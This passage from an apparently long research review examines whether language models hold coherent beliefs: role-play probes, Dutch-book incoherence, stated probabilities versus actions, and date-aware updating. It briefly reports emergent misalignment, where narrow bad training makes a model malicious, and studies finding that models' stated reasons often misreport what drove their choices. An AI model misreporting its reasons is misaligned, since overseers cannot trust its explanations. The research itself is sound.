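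Pretense and fragmentation produce the same output in the first two rows. But an instance that is pretending still has the old information while it answers "in custody", and accepts the report only for the purpose of answering. The third row shows this difference. The test is imperfect because a model could go on pretending when asked to stop, so it would help to check whether the old information also affects tasks where pretending has no point.

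An instance with no settled view has no stable entry in any row. Repeating the same question is a poor way to detect this. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that even when models answered a factual question with perfect consistency, mild interference from the context could change their answers. The answers were more stable when the models also answered related questions coherently. In the Venezuelan case, before writing "in custody" in the table, one would therefore also ask who is running the government and whether Maduro could attend a summit next week.

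If the weights were the believer, the table would need another row for a new conversation without the report, with "in office" in the first three columns. Even the learning column would then contain a contradiction, and every model that had ever found something new in a search would count as divided. Treating the weights as the believer would make ordinary learning from a document look like a defect, which is a good reason not to do so here.

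### Do role-playing models believe their lines?

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 may write that light travels through a luminiferous aether, a substance physicists no longer think exists. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether models represent such statements as true. They used ten historical figures and five generic characters from past eras. For each character, they had 120 false statements the character would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Because both sets are false, a difference in how the model represents them should come from the character.

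They produced the characters in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in four ways: a descriptive prompt, up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, and a longer procedure called Open Character Training, which also trains the model on the character's worldview and reflections about itself. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious in general.

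A probe scored each statement on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. The researchers also put the statement in the model's mouth, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and recorded how often the model stood by it. Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the statement. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
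|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable, because it uses different statements. Its probe score is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities.

Ordinary fine-tuning produced results close to those in the pretense column. The model played the character convincingly. When challenged, it stood by statements that were true both then and now in 64.9% of cases, but it usually gave up the character's false beliefs. In an exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues quote, Darwin withdraws the claim about the aether without leaving the role, explaining that he is "no physicist". The real Darwin might have done the same, so the withdrawal alone doesn't show that the model knew the claim was false, but the small change in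 the probe score is a reason to think it did.

Sturgeon and colleagues concede that such probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, which implies a score of about 0.38 before any role-play. The ordinary model therefore already placed them more than a third of the way from false to true, presumably because they sound plausible. A statement's score still weakly predicted whether the fine-tuned model would stand by it. The model stood by about 7% of low-scoring statements and 27% of high-scoring ones.

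Open Character Training reports different results on the two tests of belief. The trained model defended the falsehoods, reasoned from them, and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, so an interpretationist could fairly say that it believed in the aether. But the probe score rose by only 0.12, so anyone who judges belief by internal evidence would say that the model mostly didn't believe in it.

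Beckmann and Butlin take the study to show that Darwin is a shallow role played by the assistant, while the malicious character is a persona in its own right, with different representations of truth. This reading is natural, but emergent misalignment came from changing the weights, so someone who thinks the weights are the believer can say that training changed the weights' beliefs, without appealing to personas.

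Prompts and biographical facts in the context changed little beyond what a model says, but retrieved reports may have a different effect. A news report is evidence that US forces captured Maduro, whereas a prompt to play Darwin is no evidence that the aether exists. A sensible model should treat the two differently, and this experiment didn't test whether models do.

### Can a probe tell learning from playing along?

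Context alone can sometimes greatly change how a model internally represents whether an answer is true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed scripted conversations as if Gemma had taken part, including one in which a model comes to describe itself as a god. Answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were along this direction, but on questions about the conversation's own subject, true and false answers switched sides. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the context explicitly presented it as a story.

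The weak effect of the story suggests that a model can separate an open fiction from what it treats as fact. However, the conversations reversed the marks without giving the model good evidence, so a change in the marks doesn't prove that the model learned something. When Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and it should give wrong answers, the direction they had first found also reversed, apparently because it tracked which answer was expected. They corrected for this by including opposite-day examples when they searched for the direction again, but the role-play conversations still reversed it. If a probe scored "Maduro is in custody" as true after the model read the report, the model might have learned it or might just be going along with the conversation.

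The most direct test of the four conditions so far gives more support to the view that models have beliefs. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Changing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which supports the use condition. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires, but coherence was only moderate. Probes on single heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

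This is good evidence that large models represent truth in general and use what they represent. It is weaker evidence about a conflicted model, because coherence is the condition for belief that a conflict makes harder to meet. Changing a general truth direction can affect many claims at once, so it doesn't show that one belief about Maduro guides both the answer and the letter. Individual attention heads may also be unreliable evidence of a belief during a conflict, since some of the heads that Li, Chen and Tong studied switched between promoting the answer from training and the answer from the passage when the passage changed.

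## Can a model with conflicting beliefs act coherently?

Suppose someone asks a model how likely it is that Maduro governs Venezuela, and it answers 0.9. It then pays 85 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if he does. Someone else words the question differently, the model answers 0.1, and it sells the same bet for 15 cents. If Maduro governs, the model collects a dollar on the bet it bought and pays out a dollar on the bet it sold, and if he doesn't, neither bet pays. Either way the model loses 70 cents. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look good to the bettor but together are certain to lose money.

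The loss shows incoherence only if the model had the same evidence when it bought the bet and when it sold it. If it read the report of Maduro's capture in between, it had new evidence, and it was right to take 15 cents for a bet it now thought was worth 10. An investor who sells shares after the company admits to fraud also loses money without being irrational. A fair test of coherence therefore has to hold the evidence fixed, which some of the experiments below fail to do.

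A bookmaker can also exploit a model that learns, if its current credence doesn't match the credence it expects to have later. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls a model coherent if its current forecast equals the average of the forecasts it expects to make after its next update. Suppose a model's credence that Maduro governs is 0.9, and it assigns a 0.2 probability to its next search returning a report of his capture. Its credence would fall to 0.1 if the report arrived and rise to 0.95 if it didn't, so the average is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.78. A bookmaker can sell this model a bet that pays $1 if Maduro governs for 90 cents, along with insurance that pays 85 cents if the report arrives. The insurance costs 17 cents, which is fair by the model's own probabilities. After the search, the bookmaker buys the bet back at the model's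 new price. The model has paid 107 cents and gets back 95 whether or not the report arrives, so it loses 12 cents either way.

| | Report arrives | No report |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the bet | −$0.90 | −$0.90 |
| Price of the insurance | −$0.17 | −$0.17 |
| Insurance payment | +$0.85 | $0 |
| Sale of the bet | +$0.10 | +$0.95 |
| Total | −$0.12 | −$0.12 |

The sure loss of 12 cents is the gap between 0.90 and 0.78. Reason and colleagues show that if the gap is D, the most a bookmaker can be sure of taking is D / (1 + D) of the model's money, which is about 11% here.

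### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models will always be open to Dutch books because of how they choose their words. The argument has five premises:

- A model gives each possible next word a probability.
- It outputs either the most probable word or one drawn at random according to those probabilities.
- The probabilities respect meaning, so "yes" to "Is A true?" is as likely as "no" to "Is A not true?"
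- The model is unsure what to say about likelihoods, and no single view of them has a probability above one half.
- Each question comes in a new conversation, so the model can't see its other answers.

Let A and B be the victories of two rival candidates in an election that only one can win. In Goldstein's example, the model divides its probability among three views of their chances:

| View | Model's probability for the view | A | B | A or B |
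|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Q | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| R | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, it puts A at 30% and B at 40%. But it also puts "A or B" at 30%, because Q and R both give that figure and have a combined probability of 0.6. It will therefore pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A wins, pay $40 for the same bet on B, and sell the same bet on "A or B" for $30. Together, these trades lose $40 whoever wins.

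A person unsure among the same three views would average them, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and the sum of the two, 46%, for either. The model goes wrong because it picks the most likely statement about the odds, and the most likely statements on different questions can come from different views.

A model's choices can also be incoherent. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the preference order A, B, C, and 0.2 to each of the orders B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. It then favors A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. Someone could charge it a small fee for each swap to an option it favors until it is back to the option it started with.

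The arithmetic is correct, but the premise about uncertainty may not hold for current models. Goldstein defends the premise by pointing out that training rewards a model for matching varied text, so the model has to spread its probability over many continuations. However, a model that reasons in writing before it answers could list the three views, average them, and give nearly all its probability to "21%". The argument shows that next-word prediction doesn't guarantee coherence, which is a weaker claim than the "never" in the title.

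*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) gives a related proof that a perfectly trained text predictor would be coherent within any one context but not across contexts, because it uses the form of a question as evidence about who wrote the text. It might predict different answers about who governs Venezuela in Spanish documents than in English ones. That is sensible for predicting documents, but the language a user writes in is not evidence about who governs the country.

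Both arguments allow for coherence within one conversation. Goldstein points out that a model that has its earlier answers of 30% and 40% in context can then answer 70%. He suggests that each conversation may create its own agent, even if the underlying model isn't one. This fits the earlier decision to treat the instance as the believer.

### How large are the losses?

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how much a bettor could be sure of winning from 15 models. They gave each model a share's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They asked 14 such questions for each share and date, each in a separate session. A program then found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit.

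In one case, a model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and either one 0.8167, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor trading at prices set by these probabilities could buy separate bets on the fall and the rise, sell a bet on either one, and be sure of gaining 1.1 cents for every dollar staked.

The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More accurate models were generally more coherent, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was the most coherent in a group that included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning setting, which may partly explain this result.

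They ran further tests on GPT-OSS-120B alone. Asking all 14 questions at once reduced the profit almost to zero, which supports Goldstein's point about single conversations. Irrelevant remarks increased it, in some cases about tenfold. One of the largest increases came from a user's comment that their gut feeling was around 70%, and even a mention of that morning's coffee had an effect. A relevant news headline also increased the profit considerably, so a retrieved document might make a model better informed but less consistent.

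Goldstein's mechanism probably isn't the main cause of these losses. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, even though its settings allowed random variation, so it wasn't spreading its probability over several answers. Instead, its answers to different questions were inconsistent with each other, which in Goldstein's terms means that its probabilities failed to respect meaning.

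Most practical agents will never bet against a bookmaker, and a loss of 0.2 cents per dollar is minor compared with the loss from a bad forecast. The risk is greater for a company that runs many instances of one model as purchasing agents, since one instance might sell an item at a low price just before another buys it at a high price. A shared record of trades would largely prevent this.

For other agents, incoherence matters mainly if it changes what they do. Reason and colleagues call a model "action coherent" if removing the inconsistency from its forecasts would not change its choice. For example, a model might put the chance that Maduro is free to travel at 0.1 under one wording and 0.2 under another. Both are too low to justify inviting him to a summit, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the decision. In their experiments, which used predictive models but not chatbots, incoherence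 often changed which data a model chose to collect. How much this worsened the results depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

A model can also be coherent and wrong, as ChatGPT was when it denied the raid. Andrews adds in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that a model can satisfy the axioms of rationality while pursuing the wrong goals.

### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first test, they showed a model part of a patient's record, measured the probability it gave to diabetes, then revealed the rest and measured again. They also measured how likely the model thought the new details were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been.

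If a model starts with a 0.3 probability that a patient has diabetes, and treats the new details as three times as likely if the patient has diabetes as if not, it should move to 0.56. If it moves to 0.9 instead, the squared error is 0.11. The average squared error was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. Every model except GPT-4o predicted the diagnosis less well from the full record than from part of it.

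The measurement method may have caused much of this. The researchers had the models answer T or F, and took the probability of T as the credence. But a model with a 70% credence in diabetes could reasonably answer T every time, and the researchers would then record its credence as 100%. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that poor methods of extracting confidence may explain some of the inconsistencies.

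Their second test used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model first gave a probability for an event, then received $100 and a market price and placed a bet. In one version, the instructions implied a best stake, as a share of its money, of

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

where p is the model's credence in "yes" and m is the market price, provided that p is higher. With p at 0.35 and m at 0.25, the model should bet $13.30 on "yes". No model bet on the side that its stated probability favored more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the other side in most cases. The models did know how to bet, since all but one consistently chose the right side when the event was a fair coin toss at unfair odds. Each model also mostly picked the same side whether its instructions called for cautious or aggressive betting. It seems to have been acting on something stable that differed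 from the probability it had stated.

However, only the betting prompt included the market price, so the model didn't have the same evidence both times. The price alone doesn't explain the result, because a model whose credence fell from 0.7 to 0.55 after seeing a price of 0.45 should still have bet on "yes". But the betting prompt also instructed the model to form its own estimate first and allowed it to reason. The model may have reached a new probability and bet accordingly, in which case the bet contradicted only the earlier figure.

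In a third test, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether they defended their confident answers more often than their doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 (perfectly inconsistent) to 1 (perfectly consistent), GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. How consistent Llama looked depended on how the researchers measured its confidence. On one set of factual questions, it scored 0.64 when they sampled 100 answers and −0.89 when they used the T-or-F method.

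In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout the same patient details in two separate conversations. In one, the model stated the probability of a condition. In the other, it decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The cases involved heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children. An earlier version of the study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR as *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*

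If a model acts on the probability it states, that probability should reflect everything it knows about a patient that affects its decision. Suppose it gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of being ill. If the ones it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions used information that the 30% left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, counting GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning as two models, but the amount left out was usually small. Predicting illness from both the stated probability and the decision, rather than from the probability alone, reduced the error by about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4.

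Decisions should also shift toward diagnosis as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama 4's decisions on fever clearly broke the rule.

The failures could come from noise rather than from information that the model leaves out of its stated probability. The model reasoned from scratch in each conversation, so it might have estimated 25% for a patient in one and 35% for the same patient in the other. The stated probability would then be a noisy measure of the model's belief, and the decision would add information because it provides a second measurement.

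Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with one another. The probability that a patient is ill should equal the weighted average of the probabilities given each value of another fact, such as the patient's age group. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical baseline did, and no model was consistently best. A model can therefore act in line with its stated probabilities even when they are inconsistent with one another.

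*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) examines the reasons models give for their choices. Each model chose between two options, such as a drug with high efficacy and low safety and another with the reverse, and named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers used 400 problems to estimate how much weight the model put on each of four attributes. Those weights predicted about 80% of its choices on new problems, but the model named the attribute that contributed most, according to these weights, only 61% of the time. In one setting, the weights predicted 87% of GPT-5-nano's choices, but the attribute it named matched the one that contributed most only 37% of the time.

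Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", meaning that a model behaves as if it had stable priorities but can only partly report them. The weights are estimates, so some of the mismatches may be estimation errors. The study is also about priorities, not facts. Still, if a model sends Maduro an invitation, its explanation of the mistake could easily be wrong.

### One hidden number for each case

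*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats every answer as a noisy reading of an underlying belief. The study used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of a hidden-role party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. One asked for a probability, two asked it to choose from a scale of likelihood, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

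They then supposed that each case has a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the probability of a "yes" to decision prompt j depends on it as follows:

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). For each prompt, α and β together set the level of belief at which the model is equally likely to decide either way, and β sets how sharply its decisions change around that level. Here are two illustrative models that both have their threshold at 0.2:

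| Hidden belief z | Chance of "yes" if β = 3 | Chance of "yes" if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 67% |

Knowing z greatly helps an observer predict what the model with β = 3 will do, but barely helps with the other model. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction, the exercise would prove nothing because, as Wilder explains in a blog post, one can account for any behavior by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires.

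They estimated these curves from some of the cases. For each new case, they then inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and also did the reverse. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Adding a second hidden number for each case didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

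Smolin and Wilder also presented equivalent decisions in different ways. A model should screen a patient whose chance of disease is above one third if the instructions set that threshold, or if a missed case counts as twice as bad as a false alarm. Above the same threshold, it should accept a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept the bet than to act under the other wordings. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, showed almost no such difference.

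These results are good evidence that strong models make decisions as if they were using a single estimate. They don't show that a model stores that estimate, because the patient's details were in every prompt and the model could have worked out a similar figure each time.

The branching experiment tests how much a model's estimate depends on the particular run. The researchers took 30 cases in each area, had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In a follow-up with all 16 prompts, answers given after the same reasoning usually predicted one another better than answers given after different reasoning, which were still somewhat predictive.

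An instance therefore seems to form its own view as it reasons, one that other instances of the same model partly share. If so, experiments that measure a belief in one conversation and an action in another will underestimate how coherent each instance is.

### Why the findings differ

| Study | Strongest models tested | What it compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stated probability and bet | Same side at most 79% of the time |
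| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 | Stated probability and diagnosis | Small gap for the strongest models |
| Freedman and Toni | GPT-5-mini | Choice and stated reason | Choices 80% predictable, reasons matched 61% |
| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Terra | Sixteen answers about each case | One number predicts strong models well |
| Andrews and Sarkar | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Probabilities of related events | Sure loss of 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar |

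Capability explains part of the difference. The models in Pal and colleagues' study are much older than GPT-5.6 Terra, and Smolin and Wilder found that strong models did clearly better than weak ones. But capability doesn't explain everything, since Llama 3.1 8B was the most consistent model in the diabetes test and GPT-OSS-120B was the hardest to exploit.

The task also matters. Smolin and Wilder gave the model all the evidence at once, but models do worse when they have to revise their beliefs. In *AGM-Bench*, a test with 2,400 artificial reasoning problems, seven leading models usually accepted new information without contradicting themselves. But they also dropped unrelated beliefs, and after several revisions they still held claims that had been withdrawn. Reasoning models handled a single revision better but got worse faster over a series. Similarly, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates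 in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found that Llama 3.1 70B made too little use of an opponent's actions when estimating the opponent's poker hand. Its estimates stayed closer to what the cards alone implied.

The measures also differ in what they require. Smolin and Wilder's main score depends on whether a model acts more readily when its belief is stronger. A model can score very well even if its probabilities don't add up. The model that gave 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 to a fall, a rise and either one ranked the three events sensibly, but a bettor could still profit from the inconsistency. Most decisions only require the belief to be on the right side of a threshold, so Smolin and Wilder's kind of coherence usually matters more for practical agents.

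### A test with a real conflict

In these studies, the patient records, game transcripts and share prices were all in the prompt, and nothing the models had learned in training contradicted them, so the results show that a strong model can apply one estimate to many decisions when its sources agree. When they disagree, the task can change which source a model follows, so it might use a document in the prompt for one decision and its memory for the next. Each decision could still be reasonable given the credences guiding it at that moment, as in Elga and Rayo's theory.

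A direct test would put recall, inference and action in one context and make all three depend on the disputed fact. Researchers could collect a few hundred facts that changed after a model's cutoff, such as who leads a country or what a law requires. In the Venezuelan case, the model would read the report of Maduro's capture, do some unrelated work, and then get three tasks:

- **Recall:** state where Maduro is.
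- **Inference:** work out which of the region's leaders could attend a summit next week, from a request that doesn't mention the capture.
- **Action:** decide whether to use a booking tool to reserve a nonrefundable hotel room for him.

If booking the room gains $50 when he comes and loses $100 when he doesn't, the model should book it only if it is more than two-thirds confident that he will come. A model that answered "in custody" and then booked the room would be acting against its own answer.

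The researchers would also need runs with no report, to confirm what the model remembers. They would need runs with false reports too, because otherwise a model that believed everything it read would get a perfect score.

Smolin and Wilder's method could then show whether the conflict had fragmented the model's beliefs. If one hidden number per case still predicted all three tasks, the model would have a single view, whether or not it had accepted the report. If it took two numbers to predict them, with the recall answers following the report and the bookings following memory, that would be good evidence of fragmentation.

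The order of the tasks would matter, because a model that has just written "in custody" might avoid the booking only because it can reread that answer. The researchers should therefore also copy the context after the unrelated work and give each copy only one of the three tasks.

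## Does reasoning from the date of use resolve the conflict?

A model that reads about Maduro's capture and then reserves a hotel room for him seems to believe both that he governs Venezuela and that he doesn't. These claims no longer conflict once each has a date, because Maduro governed Venezuela in 2024 but not in February 2026. An anchored model applies this reasoning to everything it learned in training. It treats the deployment date as "now" and its memory as a report from an earlier time, much as someone returning from a winter in Antarctica treats what they knew when they left.

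To reason from the date of use, a model needs the current date, a rough idea of when its training data ends, and a sense of how quickly different facts change. When a question concerns the present, the model recalls an answer and lowers its confidence based on how long ago the answer was true and how quickly that kind of fact changes. It can then accept a news report from after the cutoff as describing something that has happened since, without concluding that its memory was wrong.

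### A belief about what time it is

Nobody can tell when to act from dated facts alone. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and knows that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, then suddenly gets up and leaves. His belief that the meeting starts at noon can't explain why he moved at that moment, because he had held it all along. He moved because he came to believe that the meeting was starting now. Perry argued that no belief expressed without "now" or a similar word would explain his behavior.

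David Lewis made a related point the same year in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so each is still ignorant of something, although no fact about the world is missing. A set of possible worlds therefore can't capture everything a person believes. Philosophers often add a position within the world and write each possibility as

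(w, i, t)

where w is a world, i is an individual and t is a time. Learning that it is now February 2026 rules out every possibility with a different t, even for someone who already knew the whole history of w.

A model could likewise know the full chronology of Venezuelan politics and still invite Maduro to a summit, if it believed the year was 2024. Training can't supply the correct belief about the current date, because instances of the same weights run on many different days. It can at most teach a rule, such as treating the date in the context as the present. Each instance would have to form the belief that it is now February 2026. A model's repeating the date from the prompt doesn't show that it has formed this belief, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that stating a year often left a model's verb tenses almost unchanged.

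### Correcting a mistake or recording a change

Logicians distinguish between changing beliefs because they were mistaken and changing them because the world has changed. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out rules for the first kind, called revision, in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). If new information contradicts what a person believes, they should give up only as much as they need to in order to accept it without contradiction. If the information is compatible with their beliefs, they should add it and keep the rest.

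Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon showed in *On the Difference Between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It* (1991) that the second rule fails when the world has changed. Suppose you know that a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If you look more closely and see the book, you should conclude that the magazine isn't there. But if a robot has just put the book on the table, the magazine might be there too.

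Katsuno and Mendelzon called the robot case an update. To update, you work out what the change would have done in each case you had thought possible. If only the book was on the table, nothing changed, and if only the magazine was there, both are there now. You should therefore believe that the book is on the table and have no view about whether the magazine is there too.

A model that reads the report of Maduro's capture should update its beliefs, because the situation has changed since 2024. If it revised them instead, it might treat its memory as an error and doubt that he governed Venezuela in 2024. Including dates in the beliefs mostly avoids this problem, because the claims about 2024 and 2026 are compatible and the model can add the new one. It still has to reconsider whatever it had inferred about 2026 from the situation in 2024, such as who would attend a summit.

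Katsuno and Mendelzon also noted that an update can't repair beliefs that were already inconsistent, because such beliefs don't describe any possible situation that could be updated. If a model has learned two different birthplaces for the same person, nothing that happened after its training cutoff will reconcile them.

### How much is an old memory worth?

A simple formula gives the confidence that a memory deserves when the model has no way to look anything up:

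c(t) = c₀ × (1 − h)ᵗ

Here c₀ is the model's confidence at its cutoff, h is the probability that the fact changes in a given year, and t is the number of years since the cutoff. If an office changes hands with probability 0.15 a year and the model's confidence about who held it was 0.99 at the cutoff, its confidence after two years should be 0.99 × 0.85², or about 0.72. The value of h is much lower for a country's capital and much higher for an AI company's newest model. The rates below are illustrative.

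| Remembered fact | Chance of change per year | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of a country | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The holder of an office | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| An AI company's newest model | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

A constant rate is crude because many offices change hands mainly after elections. If a model has learned the electoral calendar, its confidence should stay high until the handover date and then fall sharply. The right rate for Maduro is also debatable. He had been in office since 2013, which suggests a rate below 0.15, and a rate of 0.05 would leave confidence in the memory at 0.89 after two years. The formula also leaves out the small chance that someone loses an office and then regains it.

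The lower confidence affects how a model should respond to news. Suppose it retrieves a report that Maduro no longer governs Venezuela, and that such a report is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability that the report is true would be only 17% if the model's confidence that Maduro governs were still 0.99, but 89% if that confidence had fallen to 0.72. For a model that accounts for the date, an equally credible report that Venezuela had moved its capital would have only about a 20% probability of being true, because two years hardly raise the chance of such a change.

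Anchoring also gives a model a reason to search. Suppose the model gains $50 from booking the hotel room if Maduro comes and loses $100 if he doesn't, and that he will come only if he is still in office. At a confidence of 0.99, checking first would save the model an expected $1. At 0.72, it would save about $28. If the model couldn't check, it should still book at 0.72, because it needs only two-thirds to break even. An anchored model without a search tool can still make the same mistake as an unanchored one.

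### Do models keep track of when their knowledge was true?

Anchoring is harder because a model's memory often mixes information from different dates. For *Set the Clock*, Bowen Zhao and colleagues used Wikipedia tables to create 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. The largest version scored 17.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the answers for 2022, and 55.9 when an answer from any year counted. It often gave an answer that had once been correct but was out of date.

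Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with a few examples, raised the 2022 score to 27.4. Fine-tuning on answers for 2022 raised it to 27.9. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years had no such effect, so learning the answer format doesn't fully explain the gain from fine-tuning.

One of their methods, which came close to anchoring, trained the model to state the year of its latest information on each question before answering. It scored slightly lower for 2022, at 25.7, but had the highest score, 57.9, when answers correct for any year counted. Including the year also makes an answer more useful, because the user can see how old it is. The study is from 2024, and the training data partly covered the year tested. The results therefore show that a model can learn to select its most recent knowledge, but not that it will treat that knowledge as old.

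Later studies tried to move the date backward. Researchers who test models on forecasting want to use past events, but a model may remember how those events turned out. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore told models to behave as if their knowledge ended earlier than it did. Their questions covered facts that had changed, words that had gained new meanings, and events affected by something that happened after the pretended cutoff. For example, a model told that its knowledge ended in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 began after that cutoff.

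Across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the instruction worked for about 82.5% of the changed facts and 70.0% of the word meanings, but for only 19.2% of the affected events. Models that reason before answering did much better on those events. These are success rates averaged over the two prompts the researchers used:

| Model | Changed facts | Word meanings | Affected events |
|---|---|---|---|
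| GPT-4o | 86% | 72% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 57% | 14% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89% | 59% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84% | 67% | 71% |

The researchers counted any movement toward the older meaning as a success, so the figures for word meanings are less impressive than they look. The figures for affected events are more relevant to anchoring. GPT-4o could usually set aside the later fact when asked about it directly, but the fact still influenced its other answers. The letter to "President Maduro" would be a similar failure to carry a change through to its consequences. Anchoring should be easier in one respect, since it doesn't require the model to suppress any knowledge.

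Better prompts seem to help. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) introduced two prompts based on recall, which outperformed direct answers and ordinary step-by-step reasoning on three models. The gains were largest on questions only causally related to the later knowledge. Using the two prompts in sequence worked best across a range of pretended cutoffs.

To reason from the date of use, a model also has to recognize where its knowledge ends. Qian and colleagues tested this with their questions about past financial figures. GPT-5 said it did not know essentially all of the 231 facts from after its measured knowledge ended, while Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know 22% of the facts from after its own end point. GPT-5 was worse at recognizing what it did know. It said it did not know 46% of the facts from the period its knowledge covered, then answered 75% of those correctly.

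Each of these questions named a month or a date, which the model could compare with its cutoff. "Who governs Venezuela?" contains no date, so the model has to infer that the answer depends on the date. In Phan and Nguyen's test on Vietnam's merged provinces, most models failed to do this even with the current date in the prompt. Instructions about dates can also have unexpected effects. When Qian and colleagues asked models to answer as of a past date, most of the leading ones claimed less prior knowledge, but DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%.

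### What developers tell their models about dates

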